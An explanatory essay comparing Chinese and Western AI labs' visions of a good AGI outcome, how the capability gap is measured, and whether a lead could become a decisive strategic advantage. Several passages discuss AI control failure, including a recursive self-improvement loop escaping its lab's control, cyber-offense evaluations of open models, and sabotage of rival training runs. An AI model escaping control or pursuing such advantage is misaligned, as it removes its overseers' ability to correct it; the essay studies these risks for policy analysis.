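# What Chinese and Western AI labs count as a good outcome: wide diffusion, catch-up or a decisive lead

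## The labs, the gap between them and how to test a vision against conduct

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of companies in China and the United States are trying to build it, and most have at some point described how they would like things to turn out. Chinese companies mostly speak of cheap, open AI that everyone can use and that ends reliance on American technology. Western companies mostly speak of a careful company leading the field, or of a lasting lead for democracies over authoritarian governments. An end-state vision is a lab's idea of the world after AGI if things go well, whether the lab states it or its strategy implies it.

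Companies have many reasons to talk about the future, including recruitment and public relations, so the labs' statements are weak evidence of what they want. Their conduct is better evidence, but interpreting it requires knowing how large the gap between the labs is and which actions would distinguish a sincere vision from ordinary business.

### The labs

DeepSeek has the simplest ownership of the Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his hedge fund. It publishes the weights of its main models, the trained numbers that make a model work, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify them. Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Zhang Peng runs it, its shares trade in Hong Kong, and it releases its GLM models with open weights. MiniMax, Yan Junjie's company in Shanghai, also trades in Hong Kong and has published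 weights. Moonshot AI, whose chief executive Yang Zhilin returned from the United States, depends on private investors, including Alibaba. It publishes the weights of its Kimi models, sometimes under a licence that restricts their use. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, funds its Qwen team from its other businesses. It gives away many Qwen models and keeps some of the largest for paying customers.

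Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, and OpenAI, under Sam Altman, depend on outside investment and sales of their models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that both were seeking trillion-dollar valuations in their stock-market debuts. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, a smaller model, in August 2025 but sells its strongest systems only as a service. Google DeepMind, run by Demis Hassabis, is part of Alphabet and draws on Google's advertising income. It keeps its Gemini models closed, but its smaller Gemma models are open. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, gave away its Llama models for years but offered Muse Spark only as a hosted service in April 2026. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX and sometimes called SpaceXAI, sells access to Grok.

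### Chips, copying and spread

Much of the gap between the two groups comes from compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run models. The most capable models have improved largely because companies spent more on compute, and the Chinese labs have far less of it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American labs have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

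The US and its allies cause part of that shortage deliberately, through export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, an essay that argues for the possibility of an American slowdown and is not neutral, describes two chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, may not sell them to Chinese customers, and since December 2024 American rules have also covered the fast memory that AI chips need. Chinese firms could get around the controls by renting Nvidia's best chips in a Malaysian data centre, for example, without importing any. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late 2026 the US Department of Commerce also tightened the rules on such rentals.

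A lab short of compute can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Labs routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a rival's model is disputed. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation. Beijing answered that many AI companies use the technique and called the accusations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. How much distillation helps is uncertain. The Institute for Progress estimated that the difference in compute alone should put China about 13 months behind and that distillation makes up about half of that, but ChinaTalk notes that the estimate rests on little evidence.

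Diffusion, the spread of AI, has two parts: access and adoption. Access is who can obtain a model. Anyone with the hardware can obtain one with open weights, while the company chooses who can use a closed one. Adoption is how much people use the models. Open weights widen access on the day of release, but adoption depends on price and quality. In October 2026 China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, with about 85 trillion tokens (word fragments) in thirty days. This count reflects adoption among developers who shop around, and leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. ChatGPT leads among the general public, according to 80,000 Hours, which gives ByteDance's chatbot about 380 million users a month and ChatGPT more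 than twice as many every week.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

A lead is the time a follower needs to match what the leader can do now. Nobody can observe that in advance, so analysts instead work out how long ago the leader reached the level of the follower's best model today.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures the gap between Chinese and American models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. For each day since 2023, it took the best Chinese model's score and counted how long ago the best American model had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as a tie. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14, in data through December 2025. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

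A newer Epoch note, of 29 May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the American frontier is closed. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or 8 points on the index. That figure uses a lenient rule, under which an open model has caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model must actually score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch gives two reasons why even six months may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their makers tune them harder to the public ones, and closed labs do not always release their best work. On the forum LessWrong, *How far behind are open models*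 estimated the first effect and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that these models were 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models from January to September 2025. AISI gave GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and it did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. AISI also had it attack simulated company networks unaided, including one that required a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the networks it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network result, because it has fewer networks than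 short tasks, and it warns against applying either finding to other skills. It also does not claim that open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Later results were no better for the Chinese labs. On 16 October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next release, as 6 to 7 months behind on a cyber version of the index. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it the strongest open model yet at offensive hacking, but still well short of the leading American models.

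On 9 October 2026 China Daily, a state-owned newspaper, reported that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by around 3 percent, the smallest gap on record, down from about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. The 3 percent figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of Bloomberg, and China Daily did not explain how it was calculated. The article also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March.

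### Why 3 percent and half a year can both be true

Measures of the gap can differ widely, as they did in June 2026, when Zhipu released GLM-5.2. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the national gap at 6 percent that month. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, GLM-5.2 scored 51, 15 percent lower than the leader, Claude Fable 5, which scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the same index to calculate that a closed model had reached GLM-5.2's level 3.4 months earlier. AISI put GLM-5.2's lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months.

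Some of the difference comes from the choice of test. Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and El Financiero reports that most of them scored 100 percent for working functions, so that task showed almost no gap. AISI's simulated networks were hard enough to stop GLM-5.2 early in the chain. An average over easy and hard tests depends on the mix, which changes. Artificial Analysis revised its index in the autumn, adding among other things a measure of how often a model makes things up. By late November, Tom's Hardware had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, at 47. The gap was then 28 percent, up from the 3 percent reported some seven weeks earlier, partly because Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime.

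The percentage gap between two models also depends on where the scale starts. Epoch's index appears to use a convention that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In the May 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 159.4 points and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 151.6, which puts Kimi about 5 percent behind. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 as its fixed points, GPT-5.5 Pro would have 59.4 points and Kimi K2.6 would have 51.6, which would put Kimi 13 percent behind.

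Measuring the gap in months avoids that problem but has others. The lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next release, then falls all at once. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* lists three ways of dealing with this: comparing the follower with the next frontier model above it, comparing it with the next one below it, or fitting smooth curves to both series. The choice changes the result. Rankings jump for the same reason. Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by September, though it had not got any worse. A lag in months also hides how fast models are improving. If a follower stays exactly six months behind, the percentage gap shrinks when the tests become too easy for everyone and grows when the leader speeds up.

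The best estimate for late 2026 is that publicly available Chinese models trail American ones by about half a year. The gap is shorter for everyday work, often nil, and looks longer for long tasks that a model must finish alone. Chinese models are probably further behind what American labs have in-house, since Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models internal for months. ChinaTalk's essay adds two months for this, labelled as a personal estimate. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, which is at the optimistic end of estimates, and gave no method. The nine months in Tom's Hardware's headline is a projection of how wide the gap might become with tighter chip rules and better defences against distillation.

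### Three things people call a vision

Mission statements, which people often cite as a lab's vision, are so broad that almost any conduct fits them. The goal of AI that benefits all of humanity, for example, is compatible with one company owning the technology and with nobody owning it.

Every lab's strategy assumes an outcome in which the plan works, and an outsider can often reconstruct that outcome by asking what would have to be true for the spending to make sense. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies lead. That plan requires a lead of a certain size. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the governance institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found nobody with a clear answer.

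A lab's actions can also make an outcome more likely, whatever anyone there intends. A company that wants to stay ahead may sell its best model to anyone and so supply the outputs on which its competitors train. A company that publishes weights only to get noticed may still give people AI that no one can later take away, since, as AISI points out, nobody can withdraw a published model. Intentions don't change these effects, but they matter a good deal for predicting what a lab will do next, because a lab that opened its models for publicity has no reason to continue once it is famous.

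### Five tests of conduct

Outsiders can check conduct with five questions.

1. Who may use the best model? The question is about the strongest one, because a lab can give away small models and reserve the large one for a few. A vision of wide diffusion calls for few conditions of any kind. A careful leader would set conditions according to danger, and a lab that wants democracies to stay ahead would set them according to country.
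2. How far does the released model trail the best one held back? The natural measure is the number of months between a model's first use inside the company and its release. Outsiders seldom know it exactly, and a delay for safety looks much like a delay for want of chips to serve customers.
3. What does the lab do about rivals' access to chips and models? It can lobby for export controls or against them, block distillation, or publish its methods for anyone to copy.
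4. Where do its money and compute go? Training the next model, serving users cheaply, safety research and moving to home-made chips all compete for the same budget, and a budget is harder to dress up than a blog post.
5. What does it give up when the vision is costly? Occasions when the vision and the profit point in different directions are rare, and they are worth more than everything a lab does in between.

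### What plain business would predict

All ten labs are businesses or parts of one, and many of their visions involve doing what a business would do anyway. A lab's conduct is therefore evidence that it is guided by its vision only where commercial interest alone would predict something else.

An observer might start out thinking a lab is equally likely to hold its vision sincerely or to want only revenue. Each thing the lab does should then shift those odds by the ratio of how probable the act is in each case. If a sincere lab would do it 90 times in 100 and a purely commercial one 85 times, the odds move from 50:50 to only about 51:49. If the figures are 60 and 10, they move to about 86:14. The numbers are invented, but they show why a long list of acts that fit the vision can be weak evidence that the lab is sincere.

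Price cuts are almost no evidence of what a lab behind the frontier believes. Suppose a lab about six months behind sells its model for a fraction of the leader's price and explains that AI should be for everyone. That vision would lead to low prices, but so would the lab's commercial position, because a weaker product has to be cheaper to sell. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, moved most of its work to a MiniMax model and cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000. Its founder told Bloomberg Businessweek that he would simply use Anthropic if cost were no object. Open weights also push prices down, since any hosting company can run the model and undercut its maker. Nor are low prices limited to the labs that preach them. Building the coffee-shop site cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max, but only $4.35 with OpenAI's budget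 model.

Other pricing decisions would be stronger evidence. A lab would be giving up revenue if it overtook its rivals and still charged little, or if it had more demand than its chips could serve and made customers wait instead of raising prices. Even then, it might be losing money now to win the market later, so an observer would have to see whether it raised prices once its competitors had gone.

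The rule is harsh on labs whose ideals are also profitable. A lab may sincerely want cheap AI for everyone and also find it the best way to sell, yet it would get no credit under the rule. The verdict in such cases should be "unproven" rather than "insincere". A harder problem is that almost any sacrifice can be explained as an investment in reputation or hiring, and an analyst who always accepts that explanation will never find a vision. It helps to write down what a profit-seeking firm would do before looking at what the lab did, and to check whether competitors without the vision did the same.

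Government orders are a third explanation for what labs do, besides belief and profit. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off in order to protect the domestic chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that Anthropic shelved Claude Fable 5 in June to comply with an American directive that blocked foreign users. If the orders had not been reported, either episode could have looked like a company making a sacrifice for its principles.

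## Decisive advantage and how it differs from being ahead

Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. The answer depends on what the lead is for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most ambitious purpose in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". In AI policy the term often has a slightly looser meaning, a lead large and usable enough for its holder to impose terms that rivals cannot resist.

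Being ahead is much less than having a decisive advantage, since somebody leads in any race. A company that reaches a market first may keep its customers for years, as OpenAI has with ChatGPT, but it can't stop anyone from using Claude or Qwen. Military superiority comes closer but falls short when the weaker side has nuclear weapons. The United States has the strongest armed forces in the world and still cannot dictate terms to Russia.

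The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later went to run AI at Meta, draw this distinction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state has "subnuclear dominance" when it can subdue its adversaries but their nuclear weapons still deter it. It might gain this with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked a country's infrastructure. A state has a "strategic monopoly" when it can also neutralize its adversaries' nuclear weapons, for example with sensors that reveal every submarine and mobile launcher, or with a shield that stops any missiles fired in retaliation. Only a strategic monopoly meets Bostrom's definition.

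How large an advantage must be to be decisive also depends on the opponent. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, because the dominant party might also need to be safe from any weapon its rivals build later.

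Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone has superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, to the Spanish conquerors facing the Aztecs. An online reading group on Bostrom's book had debated the same example in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One member thought it a clear case, since a few hundred men had twice taken an empire of millions. Others answered that the Spaniards had also brought diseases to which the locals had no immunity and had recruited many local rebels, so better weapons alone did not explain the conquests.

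The group also disagreed about the four years after 1945 when only the United States had atomic bombs. One member argued that it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany. Nobody can settle this, because the United States never tried. But even with its lead, it did not get to dictate terms to Moscow. The American government was not willing to use the bomb that way, and a lead is not decisive if its holder won't use it.

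A company would have to grow much more than a country to gain a decisive advantage. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted in the same discussion that a team with a billion-dollar budget could raise its productivity 10,000-fold and still have a modest share of world output. At 1,000-fold, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He concluded that a decisive advantage was plausible mainly if capabilities jumped very fast and took most of the world by surprise.

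### Four premises

The usual argument that a lead in AI could become decisive has four premises.

1. AI speeds up AI research. Models write the code, run the experiments and eventually choose them.
2. The leader's gains compound. The lab with the best model gets the biggest speed-up, uses it to build a better model and pulls further away.
3. Capability turns quickly into economic and military power.
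4. Rivals cannot copy the leader's technology, steal it or deter the leader in time.

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the first two with an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. A lab could run 10,000 copies of it around the clock. Even if AI development as a whole became only ten times faster, a decade of it would fit into a year. Hendrycks and colleagues do not recommend this, because they think a lab that starts such a loop at full speed will probably lose control of it. The argument therefore also depends on the leader being able to control what it builds.

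All four premises must be true for the conclusion to hold. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have about a 24 percent chance.

### What a lead in months amounts to

One common measure of AI capability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months for both a leader and a follower that is *L* months behind. The leader's models can then handle tasks 2^(*L*/4) times as long as the follower's can. If the length doubled every two months instead, the ratio would be 2^(*L*/2).

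| Lead | Ratio if task length doubles every 4 months | Ratio if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 |
| 24 months | 64 | 4,096 |

Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would mean a ratio of 8 to 64 at the slower pace. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, explains the difference between the columns with the Tour de France, where the distance between riders grows on a downhill stretch even though the gap in seconds stays the same. Likewise, a follower that goes through the same acceleration as the leader six months later is still six months behind at the end, but the leader's models now handle tasks eight times as long as the follower's, instead of 2.8 times.

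Suppose instead that only the leader speeds up. It starts six months ahead, and its task length then doubles every two months for a year while the follower's still doubles every four. The leader's task length grows 64-fold that year and the follower's eightfold, so the ratio between them rises from 2.8 to about 23. The real lead grows from six months to 18, since the follower would need that long to reach the leader's current level at its own pace. An analyst who counted backwards, as Epoch AI does, would publish a lag of only nine months, because the leader passed the follower's current level nine months ago.

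None of these are ratios of power. A 64-fold increase in how long a model can work might matter in world politics if it goes from one day to 64 days, but not if it goes from one second to 64. The number of copies a country can run matters as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats a lab's AI workforce as the computing power it spends on running models, multiplied by a factor for how good the models are. Its figures imply that one point on Epoch's Capabilities Index is worth about as much as 16 to 35 percent more computing power. At that rate, the eight-point gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026 would equal a 3- to 11-fold difference in computing power, which is less than the 16-fold difference the Institute for Progress estimated between American and Chinese labs. The underlying data are from 2023 and combine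 two separate studies, a weakness Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the comparison suggests that chips may count for at least as much as model quality.

### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

AI speeds up AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's staff estimated in the spring of 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, though the economists think that figure is very likely too high. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, surveyed a wider group of technical workers and got an estimate of 1.4 to 2 times. Models are also getting better at deciding what to try next. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, its 2025 models made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

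A speed-up is not yet a loop that sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Even complete automation of research does not guarantee that, because ideas may get harder to find more quickly than the AI gets better at finding them. In their model the loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than one:

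- **The return to research.** This is the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power a lab needs to reach a given capability) divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the authors set it at 1.
- **The response of research to capability.** This is how much more research a lab gets done for each extra point on Epoch's index, and it is the number nobody knows.
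- **The response of capability to efficiency.** Epoch's data put it at about 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency.

For the loop to sustain itself, each index point therefore has to make research more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, more productive. For instance, switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive. The paper compares this threshold with the gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Even on the inflated estimate that researchers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point added only about 9 percent, so the loop was probably not sustaining itself.

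This conclusion is only probable, because it depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. The estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year dates from 2024 and covers only the first stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process. Using ten instead of three lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which Anthropic's 9 percent would clear. METR's highest figure, a doubling of productivity, gives a gain of only about 4 percent per point, which is below both thresholds. Research effort may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding by its own models had grown 100-fold in six months.

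The gain per point is also rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did much more for research than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and do not rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number like the one used for epidemics. The number is above one when each improvement leads to more than one further improvement. In that model, it can pass one before any acceleration is visible, so outsiders might not notice the loop start. Progress can also be fast while the number is still below one.

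In the race between labs, the threshold matters more than the speed. Below it, each gain is harder for the leading lab than the last, so a follower with the same people and chips would narrow the gap. Above it, being ahead makes a lab faster, and the follower falls further behind. A shortage of chips could keep the Chinese labs behind in either case, but they also intend to pursue self-improving AI, and Liang Wenfeng's roadmap for DeepSeek leads to it.

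A loop can also stall after it has started. AI may improve only some parts of the process, and the parts it cannot improve then hold back the rest. Some parts are also near their limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast. The paper argues that a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would cover work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, while messier work would lag. A country could then be years ahead in software but about level with its rivals in running a hospital or an army.

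### How quickly capability becomes power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a general-purpose technology, one with uses in nearly every industry, strengthens the country that spreads it fastest through its economy, and that where it was invented matters much less. He bases this on the histories of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. Technologies "only make their mark when they diffuse to a population of potential users", he said in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*. He applied the argument to AI in Good Authority's podcast *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

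Electricity is the standard example. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but the full gains in manufacturing came only in the 1920s. Factory owners at first swapped the central steam engine for an electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts, which saved little. They gained much more once every machine had its own motor, which required new factory layouts, better machine tools and central power stations.

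Militaries were also slow to adopt electricity. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) trace military electrification from the searchlights the French used during the Prussian siege of Paris to the radio intelligence of the First World War. Electrical instruments let British warships aim and fire all their guns from one central position, but only about half of the battle fleet had them in 1914. Electrifying whole armed forces took many decades. Being first with one application did not help much. Russia pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak to make full use of the technology. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

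If AI spreads like this, a lead of six months or even two years in building models is small compared with the time it takes to put them to use. Much of the early evidence fits this pattern. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

Ding and Dafoe argue that because adoption is slow and hard, it favours the military with the strongest civilian industry behind it. Other scholars have argued that commercial technologies spread quickly to weaker armies and so level the balance. The advantage Ding and Dafoe describe builds up over decades and depends on engineers, suppliers and customers. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding, 2024) argues that this is China's weak point, since China is better at producing new technology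 than at spreading it. On Ding's account, America could have a lasting advantage even if Chinese models caught up completely, and China could gain more from fixing its adoption problem than from overtaking OpenAI.

The main reply is that AI may do the work of adaptation itself. Electrification was slow partly because someone had to train the engineers and redesign the factories, and a sufficiently capable AI could do both jobs. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to use their existing factories to build better robots. The history of electrification doesn't rule this out, because electrical machinery couldn't explain how to rebuild a factory. But people would still have to pour concrete, grant permits and trust the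 AI's instructions, and an army would have to retrain its soldiers. In the German example, the quickest way to turn AI into output is also to sell it to foreigners, which is not the conclusion the reply's advocates want. Forethought expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States even if America has a big lead.

Hacking is an exception. An AI that finds and exploits software flaws is useful as soon as it works, without new factories, and its owner doesn't have to sell it to anyone. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is most likely in easily checked work, and programming is that kind of work. A leader would therefore probably gain power over other countries' computers long before it had a larger economy or a better army. That might be enough for subnuclear dominance, but disarming a nuclear state would take much more.

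### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought examines how a country could also become dominant without fighting, by growing so much faster than its rivals that they no longer mattered. Economies today grow roughly exponentially, so one eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. After AGI, output could pay for more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so larger economies would grow faster than smaller ones. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

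Its formula for an economy's size after *t* years is *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting size and *k* sets the strength of the effect. If one economy starts twice as large as another and they initially grow at 10 and 5 percent a year, respectively, the larger one is three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine.

Trade complicates this picture. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if all the other countries traded with each other, they would together be the larger economy and would pull away from it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together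 already have more than half.

Copying is the harder problem, since followers can adopt what the leader had to discover. According to Forethought, even a chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which showed how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also distill any model on sale and take apart any robot or chip they can buy. American companies would compete to sell all of these abroad, so to prevent copying the government would have to forbid sales that made the country richer. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. In its view, the most likely version is a group of democracies extending the current export controls on chips.

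American policy in 2026 only partly fit Forethought's idea of outgrowing the world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which caused industrialising countries to pull away from the rest, and presents technology exports as a means to American dominance. Exports bring revenue and make other countries depend on American suppliers, but they also spread the technology, whereas a government that wanted to outgrow the world would keep its best AI at home.

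However, a follower with few chips might copy all of the leader's methods and still get less out of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that new training methods helped more at large scale, improving efficiency about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and 1.5-fold for small ones.

### Sabotage and deterrence

Rivals who can neither copy nor catch up may still be able to stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build an AI that would give it a strategic monopoly, the others have reason to fear for their survival, whether the attempt succeeds or the AI escapes control. They can secretly corrupt the training run, launch a cyberattack on the data centre or, as a last resort, bomb it. Since every state knows this, none should dare to try. Hendrycks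 and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that governments agree in advance on how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see what happens inside them.

Sabotage would be a serious obstacle to a decisive advantage. Breaking a data centre takes much less skill than building a better model, so a country two years behind could do it. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore rejects a government-run Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that satellites would spot the site and China would act before the project succeeded.

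Sabotage of this sort has happened before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and an American cyber operation against North Korea. But governments have also held back. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Because a government may not carry out its threat, the threat is a weak deterrent against a rival that expects to gain everything.

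Stability also requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and respond, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes, and neither ability is certain. If a self-sustaining loop can start before anyone outside sees an acceleration, the other side may learn of it too late. Companies and governments will also protect their data centres better over time, perhaps with help from the AI inside them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. A government would then have to choose between starting a war over a data centre and accepting whatever AI was developed there.

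## The Western picture: a responsible leader and a lead for democracies

Western labs give two reasons for wanting to be ahead. One is that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier so that it can shape how other companies behave. The other is that companies in democracies, above all the United States, should stay ahead of those under authoritarian governments. Anthropic gives both reasons and often treats them as one, but they can conflict.

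In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei describes how a responsible leader could influence other companies by example, and where that stops working. Anthropic publishes the constitution that tells Claude how to behave, and he would like other companies to publish theirs and compete to write a good one. Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that spot and block answers useful for making biological weapons. On some models these account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of answering users. Some competitors have added classifiers too, but others have not, and any company that uses them could save money by switching them off. Amodei concludes that no company can solve this alone and that governments may have to require such safeguards.

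Democracies pursue a lead through chips, laws and alliances, which help careless American labs as much as careful ones. If Meta or xAI had the best model and Anthropic trailed by a year, democracies would still lead, and tighter export controls would do nothing to put the careful company in front. If a Chinese lab led the field and was more careful about safety than any American lab, the goal of a responsible leader would count in its favour, but the goal of a democratic lead would count against it.

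A democratic government can also threaten freedom. Suppose Washington ordered the leading lab to build a system for watching American citizens. A careful company would refuse, and the government could give the work to a less careful one. The country would keep its lead, but that lead would no longer protect freedom.

Another difficulty is that every lab can claim to be the careful one. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, has described a camp of people who think superintelligence is inevitable and therefore want their own group, such as their company, to build it. The industry's history fits this description. Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control AGI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Each time, founders who distrusted the existing leaders added another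 competitor. When Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, its president, Michael Froman, told him that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, but the founders could have been sincere and still made the race more crowded.

### How Amodei's entente changed

The best-known argument for a democratic lead is in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). Most of the essay is optimistic about what AI could do for medicine and poverty, but Amodei saw no reason why AI should favour democracy in the same way, since it would also improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one, by securing the supply of chips, building larger models quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries.

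The coalition would then use military superiority as a stick and a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot for countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the offer and giving up the competition. Democracies might then turn their temporary advantage into a durable one. Amodei called this hopeful outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

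He also hoped to change autocracies from within. Democracies would provide information and AI services that dictators could not block, including an AI adviser with the skills of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. China's leaders would have good reason to see this as a plan to overthrow them, so they would be less likely to take the bargain.

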